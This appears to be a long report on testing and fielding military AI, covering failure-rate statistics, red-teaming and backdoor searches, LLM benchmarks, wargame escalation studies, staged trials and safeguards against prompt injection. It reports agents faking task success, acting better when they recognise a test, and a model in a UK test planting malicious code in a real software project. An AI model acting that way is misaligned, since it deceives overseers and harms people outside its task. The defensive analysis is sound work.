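
After 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 failure-free trials. If the classifier makes one mistake, the upper bound on the rate rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of trials, and the testers need about 47,000 trials.

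A computer can run 30,000 stored pictures through a classifier in hours. Flying a drone over a real vehicle 30,000 times would take more than four years at a test range that can manage 20 flights a day. Testers looking for rare failures therefore depend on stored data and simulation. The guidebook accepts this but warns that a simulation may omit real-world details that affect the model, even ones no human would notice. Live trials are still needed to check that the simulation is realistic.

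The trials also have to be independent. If the 30,000 pictures are frames from 300 videos, and the classifier gets either every frame of a video right or every frame wrong, the testers have only 300 independent trials. Their upper bound is then 1 in 100, not 1 in 10,000. Readers couldn't tell this from a report that gives only the number of pictures.

Testers also need to know how many times the system will run. If a tool fails once in 10,000 uses and a headquarters uses it 100 times a year, it would fail about once a century. At the same rate, a targeting system that produces 13,000 outputs in a few weeks would, on average, fail once or twice in that time. Both estimates hold only while conditions resemble those in the test, so a test with no failures on summer images puts no limit on the failure rate in snow.

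### Why most alerts can be wrong

A classifier that seldom makes mistakes can still produce mostly false alarms if real targets are rare. Suppose a drone films 100,000 objects, of which 100 are missile launchers. If the classifier detects 95 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everything else, it will flag 95 launchers and 999 other objects.

| | Launchers | Other objects | Total |
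|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 999 | 1,094 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 98,901 | 98,906 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alerts are right, so the classifier's precision, the share of its alerts that are correct, is about 9 per cent. Its recall, the share of real launchers it finds, is 95 per cent. Its overall accuracy is 99 per cent, slightly lower than the 99.9 per cent of a program that never flags anything.

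A test set can hide the problem if launchers are much more common in it than in the field. If testers use 1,000 pictures of launchers and 1,000 of other objects, the same classifier will flag 950 launchers and ten other objects, so 99 per cent of its alerts will be right. To predict precision in the field, testers have to estimate how common launchers are there and recalculate. For half of the alerts in the table to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 per cent to about 0.1 per cent.

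Whether 9 per cent is acceptable depends on how the alerts are used. An analyst who has a few minutes for each alert may be glad to check 1,094 objects instead of 100,000. If the alerts go straight onto a target list, more than nine in ten entries will be wrong. The guidebook gives the example of a chemical-attack detector whose contractor is paid for catching as many attacks as possible. Training would then favour a detector that raises the alarm at almost anything, perhaps so often that troops couldn't use it. Testers need to ask commanders how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one missed attack, and check that the developer trained the model to match that answer.

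### What red-teaming adds

These calculations deal with accidents, whereas a backdoor operates when the attacker chooses. If the trigger appears in a share p of test inputs, the chance of meeting it at least once in n tests follows the same formula as repeated injection attempts:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a trigger appears in one picture in 10,000, a test of 30,000 pictures has a 95 per cent chance of including it, but only a 3 per cent chance if it appears in one in a million. A sensible attacker chooses a signal that never occurs by accident, like the blue sticker in the fruit sorter, so adding ordinary test pictures hardly helps.

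A red team looks for a system's weaknesses, using the result of each attempt to choose the next. For example, it might find that netting over a launcher's wheels lowers the classifier's score from 0.93 to 0.81, then add mud, then try a lower camera angle, until the classifier misses the launcher. A random sample might never include that combination. The guidebook recommends such searches for failures "lurking between the design points" of an ordinary test plan. They can succeed where a fixed list of attacks fails, as Nasr and colleagues found with prompt injection.

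A successful red-team attack proves that a weakness exists and gives engineers something to fix. It doesn't give a failure rate for ordinary use, because the team picks the hardest cases it can think of. In a pilot described by DefenseScoop (2025), the Pentagon's AI office used crowdsourced red-teaming to test chatbots intended for military medicine, which exposed biases that could affect care. The number of such findings depends on the testers' skill as well as the chatbot's quality.

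A failed search is harder to interpret. The 3/n bound doesn't apply, because the attempts aren't a random sample of what an enemy might do. A team that tries 5,000 English instructions against a document assistant learns little about instructions in Russian. A million guesses would cover almost none of the 10²⁵ possible five-token triggers.

Testers can measure how much a failed search means by giving the search team some models with planted backdoors and counting how many it finds. Suppose 1 per cent of downloaded models have backdoors and the team finds 20 per cent of the planted ones. If it then finds nothing in a new model, the chance that the model has a backdoor falls only from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent. If it had found 90 per cent of the planted ones, the chance would fall to 0.1 per cent. These estimates hold only if the planted backdoors are as well hidden as an enemy's would be.

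### Tests for language models

A launcher classifier has one right answer for each picture, but a summary can be good in many ways, and its quality depends on the user, the documents and the wording of the request. O'Brien (2025), in *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems*, lists features that testers should vary, from typing errors and military jargon to obsolete documents that contradict current ones. Ten such features with three settings each have 59,049 combinations. With combinatorial testing, one of the methods named in the Pentagon's manual, 15 well-chosen combinations are enough to include every pair of settings. They could still miss a fault that appears only when three particular settings occur together.

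O'Brien also suggests questions aimed at known weaknesses of language models. Some contain a false assumption that the model should correct. Others have no answer in the documents, so the right response is "I don't know". Testers can also repeat a question to see whether the answer changes. Different wording of the same answer may be harmless, but switching between a right answer and a wrong one is a problem. They can also reply "Are you sure?" to see whether the model abandons a correct answer when the user questions it.

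Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions with a scoring method. O'Brien compares them to developmental testing because they help rank models but may not predict how well a model will support a real task. In 2024 the Pentagon's AI office hired Scale AI to create more relevant benchmarks. According to DefenseScoop (2024), the year-long project was to produce test sets for military work such as organising the findings in after-action reports.

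Developers can also train a model on a benchmark's questions, either deliberately or accidentally because the questions are on the web. The model's score then rises even though it is no better at the job. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reported in July that the US standards agency will grade models on data it keeps private. This is one remedy, and it serves the same purpose as the Pentagon manual's independent test set.

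In March 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for proposals under the name MYSTIC DEPOT. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’* describes plans for software that gives the same tasks to any company's model, then scores and reports the results. The harness should run on unclassified, secret and top-secret networks, simulate poor communications and launch automated red-team attacks. Officials also asked for "gaming resistance", meaning protection against high scores that don't reflect real ability.

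MYSTIC DEPOT would also compare people working alone, AI working alone and the two together. A team can do worse than its better member, for example if an analyst drops a correct judgement after reading a confident but wrong answer from the AI, and a benchmark of the model alone could not reveal that. But the harness would be only as good as its tasks and scoring rules, and writing those for top-secret work takes experts who have other duties.

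The US Army's GUARD project (Generative Unwanted Activity Recognition and Defense) examines unpredictable behaviour instead of scores. DefenseScoop's *Army moves to assess AI’s ‘unpredictable behaviors’ and safeguard autonomous systems* reported in January 2026 that the Army would pay up to about $6.3 million for a prototype built by the research organisation Battelle. The software is meant to represent a system's behaviour as a graph of inputs, actions and events, and to produce a "risk profile". For example, analysts could see from the graph, before a field test, that a drone that loses radio contact while low on fuel flies home by the shortest route, even across a friendly unit's firing area. However, a graph built from observed behaviour will leave out a backdoor that never operated during observation.

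### Judgement and escalation in wargames

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) also tested how five language models behave in simulated international crises. The models played the leaders of eight imaginary countries, and each turn every country chose from actions ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases one launched nuclear weapons.

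Newer models are more capable but not obviously more cautious. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran 21 simulated nuclear crises between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of them. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but became far more aggressive when the game had a deadline. A tester who had run only open-ended games would have approved the model without seeing how it behaved under a deadline.

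These results have no pass mark, because experts disagree about the right move in a crisis and sometimes escalate themselves, but they can be compared with the choices of human players. Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, gave the same fictional US–China crisis to national security experts and to language models. The two groups broadly agreed but differed significantly in which individual actions they chose. Models face no real consequences in a game and may respond to it as fiction, so the rate of nuclear use in a simulation is not a forecast of what they would do in a real crisis.

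Wargames are more useful for detecting when advice changes for no good reason. Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, asked seven models about 400 scenarios and found that the models often recommended less forceful action when advising China and Russia than when advising the United States and Britain. A tester can check for this without knowing the best answer, by changing only the country's name and comparing the replies. If a planning assistant's advice also changes with the order of the options or the length of the briefing, staff shouldn't rely on it to choose between the options.

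### Agents that cheat

Agents can also appear to complete a task without doing it. An agent told to reconcile two supply databases might delete the records that don't match and report success. The agent would pass a test that checks only whether the databases agree, so testers also have to inspect what it did.

An agent that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use, so test tasks should look as much like ordinary ones as possible. A result applies only to the version tested. Two versions from the same company can behave differently, as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro did under prompt injection, so approval for "Gemini" would mean little unless it named the version.

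### When the model changes

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy aims to give staff new commercial models within 30 days of their public release, but the Pentagon has not always moved that fast. It announced on 9 February 2026 that it would add ChatGPT to GenAI.mil (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon adding ChatGPT to its enterprise generative AI platform*), and the model became available 203 days later. Models can also change for reasons unrelated to quality. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described a fast-tracked move of all classified AI work to other companies' models.

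The Pentagon's manual requires a programme to decide in advance which changes will trigger new tests after fielding. Replacing the model should clearly be one of them. O'Brien warns that even small changes to a system can noticeably alter its performance, and recommends repeating experiments after updates. How much testers must repeat depends on whether the earlier evidence was about the model or about something the update left unchanged.

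| Evidence from the old model | Use after a replacement |
|---|---|
| Independent test questions and scoring rules | Reusable if the new model's developer hasn't seen them |
| Results of people working without AI | Reusable while the task stays the same |
| Tests of access controls outside the model | Mostly reusable, after a check that the new model connects properly |
| Accuracy and false-alarm rates | A baseline only; measure again |
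| Successful red-team attacks | Run them again, then search for new ones |
| Failed red-team searches | Almost no value for the new model |
| Checks for poisoning and backdoors | Start again, because the weights are new |
| Trials with users | Repeat where errors matter, because users learned the old model's habits |

An unchanged average score does not show that a new model makes the same errors as the old one. Suppose each model answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly. They could share the same 50 errors, or the new model could have fixed all 50 and made 50 others. In the second case, users who had learned to double-check the old model's dates, for example, would be checking the wrong things. Testers should compare the models question by question and pay most attention to questions the old model answered correctly.

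Some of this testing fits into 30 days. Testers need about 2,300 questions for each model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the error rate has doubled from 1 to 2 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold. Five experts, each taking five minutes per answer, can grade the new model's answers in a working week, and the old model's grades already exist. A test of this size may be enough for a tool that drafts memos, but it is far too small to show that a targeting system fails less than once in 10,000 times. It also leaves little time for trials with users.

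Staff are scarce as well. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted 378 reported uses of AI across the Pentagon as of February, and one of the jobs of the department's Responsible AI division was to build trust through testing and monitoring. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the division had filled only three of its ten posts that month. Pentagon staff have also built tens of thousands of agents on GenAI.mil, and replacing the underlying model could change how each one behaves.

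Nobody can retest all of those agents in a month, so testers have to start with the ones whose errors could do the most harm. The Pentagon could meet its 30-day goal for low-risk work and keep the old version for the rest until the new one passes. If the old model must be removed by a fixed date, as with the move away from Anthropic, units whose replacement isn't ready would have to work without AI until it is. Testers can prepare for that by keeping an up-to-date set of independent test questions and a record of how well people do the job unaided.

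## Experimenting in stages

After formal testing, an army can keep learning about a system by gradually relying on it more. At each stage, the army lets the system do something slightly riskier, in conditions that limit the harm if it fails. It moves to the next stage only if the system meets standards the army set beforehand.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends repeated rounds of simulated and live testing for systems that act physically without continuous human control. It leaves out decision aids that don't act physically, such as an assistant that labels buildings for target planners, although a wrong label can also lead to deaths.

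### Six stages for one assistant

A headquarters that wants to use such an assistant would start with simulation, in which engineers test it on invented towns with missing records and contradictory reports. The assistant can fail thousands of times without hurting anyone, and the engineers learn how it handles situations that are too rare or dangerous to stage. But a simulation contains only what its builders thought to include.

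In replay, the assistant labels buildings from past operations, using only cases where investigators have since established what the buildings were used for. The engineers have to restore each record to how it stood on the day of the operation. If they leave in a correction from a month later that identifies a building as a clinic, the assistant will label it using information it wouldn't have had at the time. Replay also can't show how events would have gone if planners had received different advice.

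In silent running, the assistant uses current data to label the same buildings that the analysts label. Software stores its answers where neither analysts nor planners can see them, so a mistake can't affect an operation. The headquarters learns how the assistant handles late reports and broken data feeds, and how often its labels differ from the analysts'.

Suppose the analysts and the assistant label the same 2,000 buildings and disagree about 120. Specialists find that the analysts were right about 70 of these, the assistant about 40 and neither about 10. The assistant therefore made 80 errors on the disputed buildings and the analysts made 50. The specialists also check a random 200 of the 1,880 buildings on which the two agreed and find two errors, which suggests about 19 shared errors among the 1,880. Including these, the assistant's error rate is about 4.9 per cent and the analysts'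 about 3.4 per cent. If the specialists had treated the analysts' labels as the truth, they would have counted 40 of the assistant's correct answers as mistakes and missed the shared errors.

The comparison is unreliable if analysts see the assistant's answers and change their own. Silent running also doesn't show how people would use the answers. Exercises test this by having staff work with the assistant in an invented operation. Organisers can plant known errors and count how many the staff catch, or switch the assistant off halfway to see whether the staff can carry on. The results may be too optimistic, because people in an exercise may check more carefully than tired people in a war. An agent connected to a real network could also do damage outside the exercise, for instance by ordering fuel for a convoy that doesn't exist.

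In restricted live use, one team might label only warehouses far from any town for 90 days, with an analyst checking every label before a planner sees it. Some faults appear only at this stage. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the most worrying behaviour of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview emerged during monitored use inside the company, after a 24-hour review had allowed that use to begin.

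In the wide-use stage, the army lifts most of the restrictions. Errors too rare to show up in a few thousand labels will now occur, so the army has to keep measuring how often the system errs.

The headquarters could set criteria like these, with thresholds invented for illustration:

| Stage | Move on when | End the trial when |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The assistant flags missing and contradictory records in every scripted case | Results depend on details of the simulation that have no real counterpart |
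| Replay | It makes no more errors than analysts did on the same cases | The cases turn out to be in its training data |
| Silent running | It makes no more errors than analysts over eight weeks | Anyone uses its answers for real work |
| Exercises | Staff catch nine in ten planted errors and can finish without it | It reaches a live system |
| Restricted live use | Reviewers check 3,000 labels and find no clinic, school or other protected site marked as military | A later check finds such a label that a reviewer missed |
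| Wide use | No further stage | Its error rate passes the limit, or the developer changes the model |

If a result meets neither criterion, the assistant goes back for repair. With the figures above, the assistant would not get past silent running. The 3,000 clean labels would put the rate of the worst error below about one in 1,000, by the 3/n rule for failure-free trials.

### Why the criteria come first

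The headquarters has to choose these numbers before the trial, because afterwards it could find a reason to pass almost any tool. Suppose the limit is two errors in 100 labels and the assistant's true error rate is 5 per cent. The assistant has a 12 per cent chance of passing by luck in a single week of 100 labels. If its sponsors can extend the trial until it has a good week, its chance of passing within ten weeks rises to 72 per cent.

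Sponsors can also switch measures and report speed or user satisfaction if accuracy is disappointing. They may do this in good faith, since by then they have spent money and made promises, and the staff may like the tool.

Stopping criteria matter most when something surprising happens and there is little time to think. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes the rules for a flight test in which a neural network would steer a wingman aircraft. Engineers would plan every scenario in advance and run it in simulation first. If anything unforeseen happened, the pilots of both aircraft would take control and end the test without having to work out whether the surprise was dangerous.

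The criteria may turn out to be wrong. The headquarters can then write better ones and repeat the stage with new cases. But if it changes the criteria partway through a stage, it is choosing the standard after seeing results.

### The X-62A

The X-62A VISTA is a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that belongs to the US Air Force Test Pilot School. DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme used it to test whether learning software could fly a fighter safely in a dogfight, a close-range fight between aircraft.

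Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reported that the software first taught itself in "billions" of simulations, where it consistently beat human pilots. But the simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe, so a manoeuvre that won the simulated fight might have broken a real aircraft. The team added structural limits before live flights began in late 2022.

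Safety pilots sat in the X-62A, ready to take over from the AI. According to DARPA (2023), the first flights had no major problems but differed in some ways from the simulations. In 2023 the X-62A flew dogfights against crewed F-16s, starting with defensive manoeuvres and attacking only later. Kohler (2024) reported that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, and that the safety pilots never had to switch the AI off during the dogfights.

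Kohler counted 21 test flights in total, while the magazine counted 21 before the dogfights. Either way, the number is small, and even 21 flights without an intervention are compatible with a true intervention rate of about one in seven flights. The team also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the testing, so the flights did not all test the same system.

The fast changes were possible because the safety of the aircraft didn't depend on the new software. An official quoted by AFRL, the Air Force Research Laboratory, credited the X-62A's safety trip system, which allowed the team to fly an agent, update it from the flight data and fly it again within hours. (Automatic overrides of this kind are a subject of the next section.)

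The Air Force classified the results of the dogfights, so the public evidence covers safety but not whether the AI won. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that, as of May 2025, the X-62A had not used real-world sensors, flown in contested environments, met adversaries who weren't cooperating with the test, or attempted missions other than air combat.

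The Air Force has since started to fill the first of these gaps. In April 2026, AI agents used live data from an infrared sensor to steer the X-62A towards other aircraft, completing 27 intercepts in eight flights (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). Calculating a success rate would also require the number of attempts. A parallel programme tested safety rules that stop the software from exceeding limits set by its users (Kohler, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*).

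In July DARPA (2026) announced that AI was also flying modified standard F-16s, with a pilot aboard who can take control by flipping a switch. The programme manager, Brigadier General James Valpiani, said "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI would perform in a real war and how far people could trust it there.

### The DASH experiments

DASH, the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, is a series of US Air Force experiments with decision-support tools. In a typical two-week event in Las Vegas, software teams build tools for one part of a battle manager's job and crews try them in a simulated fight. In the first DASH, ExecutiveGov reported, crews played a scenario with their existing tools and then a similar one with the prototypes. This gives a human baseline, which many trials lack. However, the crews had more practice by the second run, which may account for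 some of any improvement. Having half the crews use the prototypes first would separate the effect of practice from the effect of the tools.

DASH 2, in July 2025, focused on choosing the best available weapon for a target. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* describes how developers sat beside battle managers during 45-minute simulations and used their feedback to improve the tools. One battle manager said the task took about ten minutes without AI. The tools made recommendations in less than ten seconds and were about as accurate as people, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*.

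The size of the speed-up depends on how it is measured. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind DASH, said the tools were sixteen times faster. A general quoted in Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can* said that staff had produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while AI had produced ten in about eight seconds. That makes the AI about 120 times faster overall and 400 times faster per plan, but the general added that its plans were not necessarily fully viable.

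One company's recommendations in DASH 2 were valid about 70 per cent of the time. Ohlund said a single fix would have raised this above 90 per cent, but that is a prediction. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems, or about 300 per problem. If 30 per cent of those were invalid, a battle manager would have to avoid about 90 invalid options for each problem. The tools rank their options, but the ranking might also be wrong.

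DASH 3, in September 2025, tested complete courses of action, such as a plan for protecting a disabled ship. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports the Air Force's main result, that the best AI tool produced plans in under a minute and 97 per cent of them were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans met that standard.

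Those figures compare the best of several tools with typical human performance, and an army would have to pick its tool before knowing which was best. Ohlund gave further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The problems were deliberately outside the crews' normal training, and one participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Crews also worked under time pressure with unclassified stand-ins for the data they normally use. The company with the best tool had reformatted every spreadsheet and rewritten the briefing material so its software could read them, and a headquarters under attack might not have time to do that.

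Assessors in DASH 3 judged only whether a plan was viable, not how it would turn out against an enemy. The experiment did not fully simulate weather, so organisers introduced it by hand with notices of closed airfields and delays. Making courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan in the Air Force's model. Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

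In May 2026 the Air Force began joining such tools. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* describes an experiment in which one tool identified objects, the next matched weapons to them and a third generated plans. Errors add up along such a chain. If three tools make independent errors and each is right 97 per cent of the time, all three will be right 91 per cent of the time. If each is right only 70 per cent of the time, that figure falls to 34 per cent. Ohlund reported a large gain in speed before the data had been fully analysed.

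In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley quotes an officer who plans to move each tool "validated" in DASH onto the classified networks that crews would use in war. A DASH result alone would be weak support for that step, because the experiments did not use real data. Running the tools silently on the classified network could test them on real data without putting an operation at risk.

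### Rival models in the theatre commands

In March 2026, three days after Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the Pentagon began comparing language models to replace the company's Claude. According to a Bloomberg story in The Star, *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic*, 25 "power users" in five theatre commands, which run US operations in different parts of the world, tried models from OpenAI, Google and others. They worked on a platform separate from the Maven Smart System, so a bad answer wouldn't go straight into Maven.

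A senior official said that the models answered the same prompts differently and that changing the prompts helped improve each model's answers. The official wouldn't share any scores or rankings, so outsiders can't tell whether the comparison measured accuracy or mainly which model people liked.

Preferences from 25 people are weak evidence. If the users had no real preference between two models, there would still be about an 11 per cent chance that at least 17 of them chose the same one. The chance drops below 5 per cent only when at least 18 agree. Even a unanimous choice wouldn't show that a model was accurate, because users may prefer confident, well-written answers. Power users also know how to work around a model's faults, whereas an ordinary planner may not.

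The Pentagon had given itself six months to stop using Claude, on which Maven relied heavily in operations against Iran. Comparing replacements could show which was best, but the deadline made it hard to conclude that none was good enough.

### A test that reached real people

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute was testing how well AI agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. In one run, Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, tried to add malicious code to a real public software project unrelated to the test.

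On the morning of 28 July, security monitoring flagged suspicious data leaving a test system. According to UK AISI, the testers began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, found what it had done, declared a security incident and stopped all related evaluations. Agents had acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs, according to the institute's figures, quoted in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions the institute catalogued, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

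iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported that the institute said its test conditions did not reflect commercial use. This difference matters for estimating the risk to ordinary customers, but less for armed forces, which may also want models that are connected to real systems and have fewer restrictions.

One lesson is to isolate tests with controls outside the model, because a model may not follow an instruction to stay within the test. If a test needs a few websites, engineers can provide copies or let the agent reach only those sites. An army testing a logistics agent could connect it to a copy of the supply system that can't place orders.

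Engineers also have to check that the isolation works. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests because an outside partner's test environment was misconfigured. Anthropic later counted four such incidents. In each, the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but it was connected. A technician could find a fault like this in minutes by trying to reach the outside world from the test system before each trial.

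The stopping rule should apply as soon as an agent crosses a boundary, whether or not anyone has been hurt. The institute's staff were right to stop related tests as well as the run that caused concern, since their investigation found the same kind of behaviour elsewhere. They could do so only because monitoring was already in place and people were available to respond. An unattended overnight trial needs software that cuts the connection automatically.

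### Test ranges and sandboxes

A sandbox is an isolated environment where people can try software without affecting live systems. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) lists AI sandboxes among the requirements of the fiscal 2026 defence act (section 1534). The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy includes Ender's Foundry, a project to build AI-enabled simulations. For testing on a larger scale, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) proposed a virtual proving ground at the Pentagon for AI and autonomous systems, starting with a study of what it would need.

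The facilities already in use are more specialised. The X-62A and the modified F-16s test aircraft-control software in flight. The Las Vegas laboratory now runs the DASH experiments routinely, and the Air Force Research Laboratory has built government-owned software that lets competing companies' tools exchange data there. This makes it easier to replace one tool and rerun the same scenario. However, the laboratory is unclassified, so tools must still be shown to work on secret data elsewhere.

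Shared facilities would save the most effort if the military services accepted one another's results. Courtney found that the services have no common standard for how much evidence is enough. If the Air Force certified a model for monitoring aircraft engines and the Navy wanted to adapt it for ship turbines, the Navy's testers would not even have to read the Air Force's evidence.

### How a pilot becomes indispensable

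Once a unit has a trial tool that works, its workload grows to what the tool can handle. An air battle manager in the May 2026 experiment said, in a statement quoted by DefenseScoop, that one task had taken the team 50 minutes to an hour and that with the tool they could do five or six in the same time. If commanders start to expect six tasks an hour and the tool then fails, the team can do only one of them. Hiring enough people to do the rest by hand would take far longer than switching on the tool did.

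The old way of working also disappears as staff stop practising it, newcomers never learn it and other offices design their software around the new tool's output. Ending the trial then looks more dangerous than continuing it, even if the tool has missed its performance goals.

War speeds up experimentation. Seck (2026) reported in *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury* that US Air Force special operations forces used available machine-learning tools in combat during the 2026 campaign against Iran. Their commander, Lieutenant General Michael Conley, said that "necessity had been the mother of invention". Using a partly tested tool may be right when aircraft are in danger, but success in an emergency doesn't replace the stages of testing that were skipped. Crews who come home safely will also be reluctant to give up the tool while testers complete those stages.

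Official policy also encourages wider use of AI. The January 2026 strategy orders a funding review of exercises that do not "meaningfully incorporate" AI, which discourages units from practising without it. In April the Department of the Air Force (2026) announced a move from "deliberate experimentation" to "enterprise-wide operationalization", meaning use throughout the organisation.

A headquarters can guard against dependence on an AI tool by giving each trial an end date, when the tool switches off unless someone approves another stage. It can also cap the extra work that planners take on during the trial, and have the staff work without the tool one day a month. If the same tasks take them longer by hand each month, the headquarters can see that they are becoming dependent while some of them still remember the old method.

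## Limits and monitoring once a system is in use

A unit that can still do its work by hand can keep operating if it restricts its AI tool, or switches it off for a week while engineers look for a fault. Ordinary software enforces the strongest restrictions, so they work however badly the model behaves. The weakest depend on another model detecting a problem.

### Permissions

Restricting an AI system's access limits the damage it can do. The brigade's assistant needs to read captured documents and show summaries to an analyst, but it doesn't need to change those documents, open the brigade's own plans or contact the drone unit. If its account lacks permission to do those last three things, a hostile paragraph in the fuel ledger might still make the model try to cancel a drone flight, but the scheduling system will reject the request.

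This works only if the assistant has its own account. If it runs under the account of a colonel who can open everything, the hostile paragraph could make it open anything the colonel can. Engineers can also issue permissions that cover a single task and expire when it ends.

Some permissions are dangerous only in combination. An enemy can steal the brigade's plans through the ledger only if the assistant reads hostile text, can open the plans and can send information out. Taking away any one of these abilities prevents the theft. An engineer who approves permissions one at a time could miss the danger, since permission to send email is fairly harmless for an assistant that reads only published regulations.

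Permissions can also limit quantities. Suppose an agent may order up to 5,000 litres of fuel at a time. A hundred orders of that size would total 500,000 litres, so the agent also needs a daily cap.

Every restriction makes the tool less useful, so users will ask for exceptions. Permissions also can't stop the assistant from leaving a river crossing out of its summary.

### Keeping hostile text away from the part that acts

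Some jobs require an agent to read text from outsiders and then act on it. A logistics agent, for example, may have to read suppliers' emails and change delivery dates. Engineers can use a design like that of Debenedetti and colleagues, with separate models for planning and reading:

1. From the officer's request, the planning model writes a plan to open today's emails, take an order number and a new date from each, and update those orders.
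2. The reading model opens each email and fills in a form with those two fields.
3. Ordinary software checks that the order belongs to that supplier and that the date falls within the next year. It then makes the change.

If an email contains an instruction to forward the brigade's stock list, the agent does not forward it, because the plan has no forwarding step and no field in the form can hold an instruction. A field with 365 permitted dates can carry about 8.5 bits (log₂ 365), less than two letters of the alphabet. A free-text field for the reason for a delay would let an attacker send much more, so the software should show that field only to people, never to the planning model.

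A dishonest supplier can still give a false date. The agent also can't follow up on anything unexpected, because the planning model finishes the plan before the reading model opens an email. That matters little in logistics, but an intelligence analyst often reads captured documents to find something unexpected. The brigade could let its assistant suggest extra steps and have the analyst approve each one.

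### Fixed checks on outputs

Ordinary code can check an output before anyone uses it. For a proposed target, it can check that the coordinates lie inside the area of the operation. It can also block any target too close to a place on the no-strike list, which covers places such as hospitals that forces may not attack. If the software can't open the list, it should block the target rather than skip the check.

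Clever wording has no effect on checks like these, but they catch only the errors their rules describe. Suppose a check rejects any position outside the area of an operation, which is 20 by 20 kilometres with its edges on 10-kilometre grid lines. Each position has ten digits, five for metres east and five for metres north within a 100-kilometre square. If the assistant gets one random digit wrong, the position falls outside the area only when that digit is one of the two that count tens of kilometres, and then in eight cases out of nine. The check therefore catches about 18 per cent of single-digit errors.

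In a better design, the model picks a record from the building database and software copies the coordinates from it, so the model never writes coordinates itself. This prevents the model from mistyping them, but it can still pick the wrong building.

The no-strike list protects a clinic only if the clinic is on it. If planners compiled the list and the building database from the same outdated survey, the database will show the clinic as a depot and the list will omit it.

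### Filters that are themselves models

No fixed rule can catch every hostile instruction or reckless action, so developers also use models as filters. One filter might scan incoming documents for text that looks like orders to an AI. Another might check whether an agent's next action fits what the user asked for.

Filters can catch attacks that nobody wrote a rule for, but an attacker can search for wording that gets past both the filter and the main model. In Anthropic's coding tests of Claude Fable 5.1, filters on incoming text stopped most attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but a persistent attacker still succeeded in nearly every scenario. UK government testers have found newer models harder to monitor.

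As with filters on training data, false alarms limit how strict these filters can be. A busy office that gets too many may start releasing held documents without reading them, which would make the filter useless.

### Run-time assurance

In run-time assurance, a simpler, trusted mechanism overrides a complex one that is about to break a safety limit. The X-62A's safety trips overrode AI pilots in this way. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which overrides human pilots, has a much longer record. The Air Force Research Laboratory, Lockheed Martin and NASA developed it to stop pilots from flying working aircraft into the ground. According to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024), such crashes account for 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths.

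The system has a map of the terrain and knows the aircraft's position. It repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up at that moment, and finds the smallest clearance along that path:

m = minimum over t of [z(t) − g(t)]

Here z(t) is the aircraft's height at time t and g(t) is the height of the ground beneath it. The system does nothing until m falls to a small safety margin above zero, then takes control and pulls up. On the F-35A, it first prompts the pilot to act, and it hands back control after the recovery (Host, *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As*).

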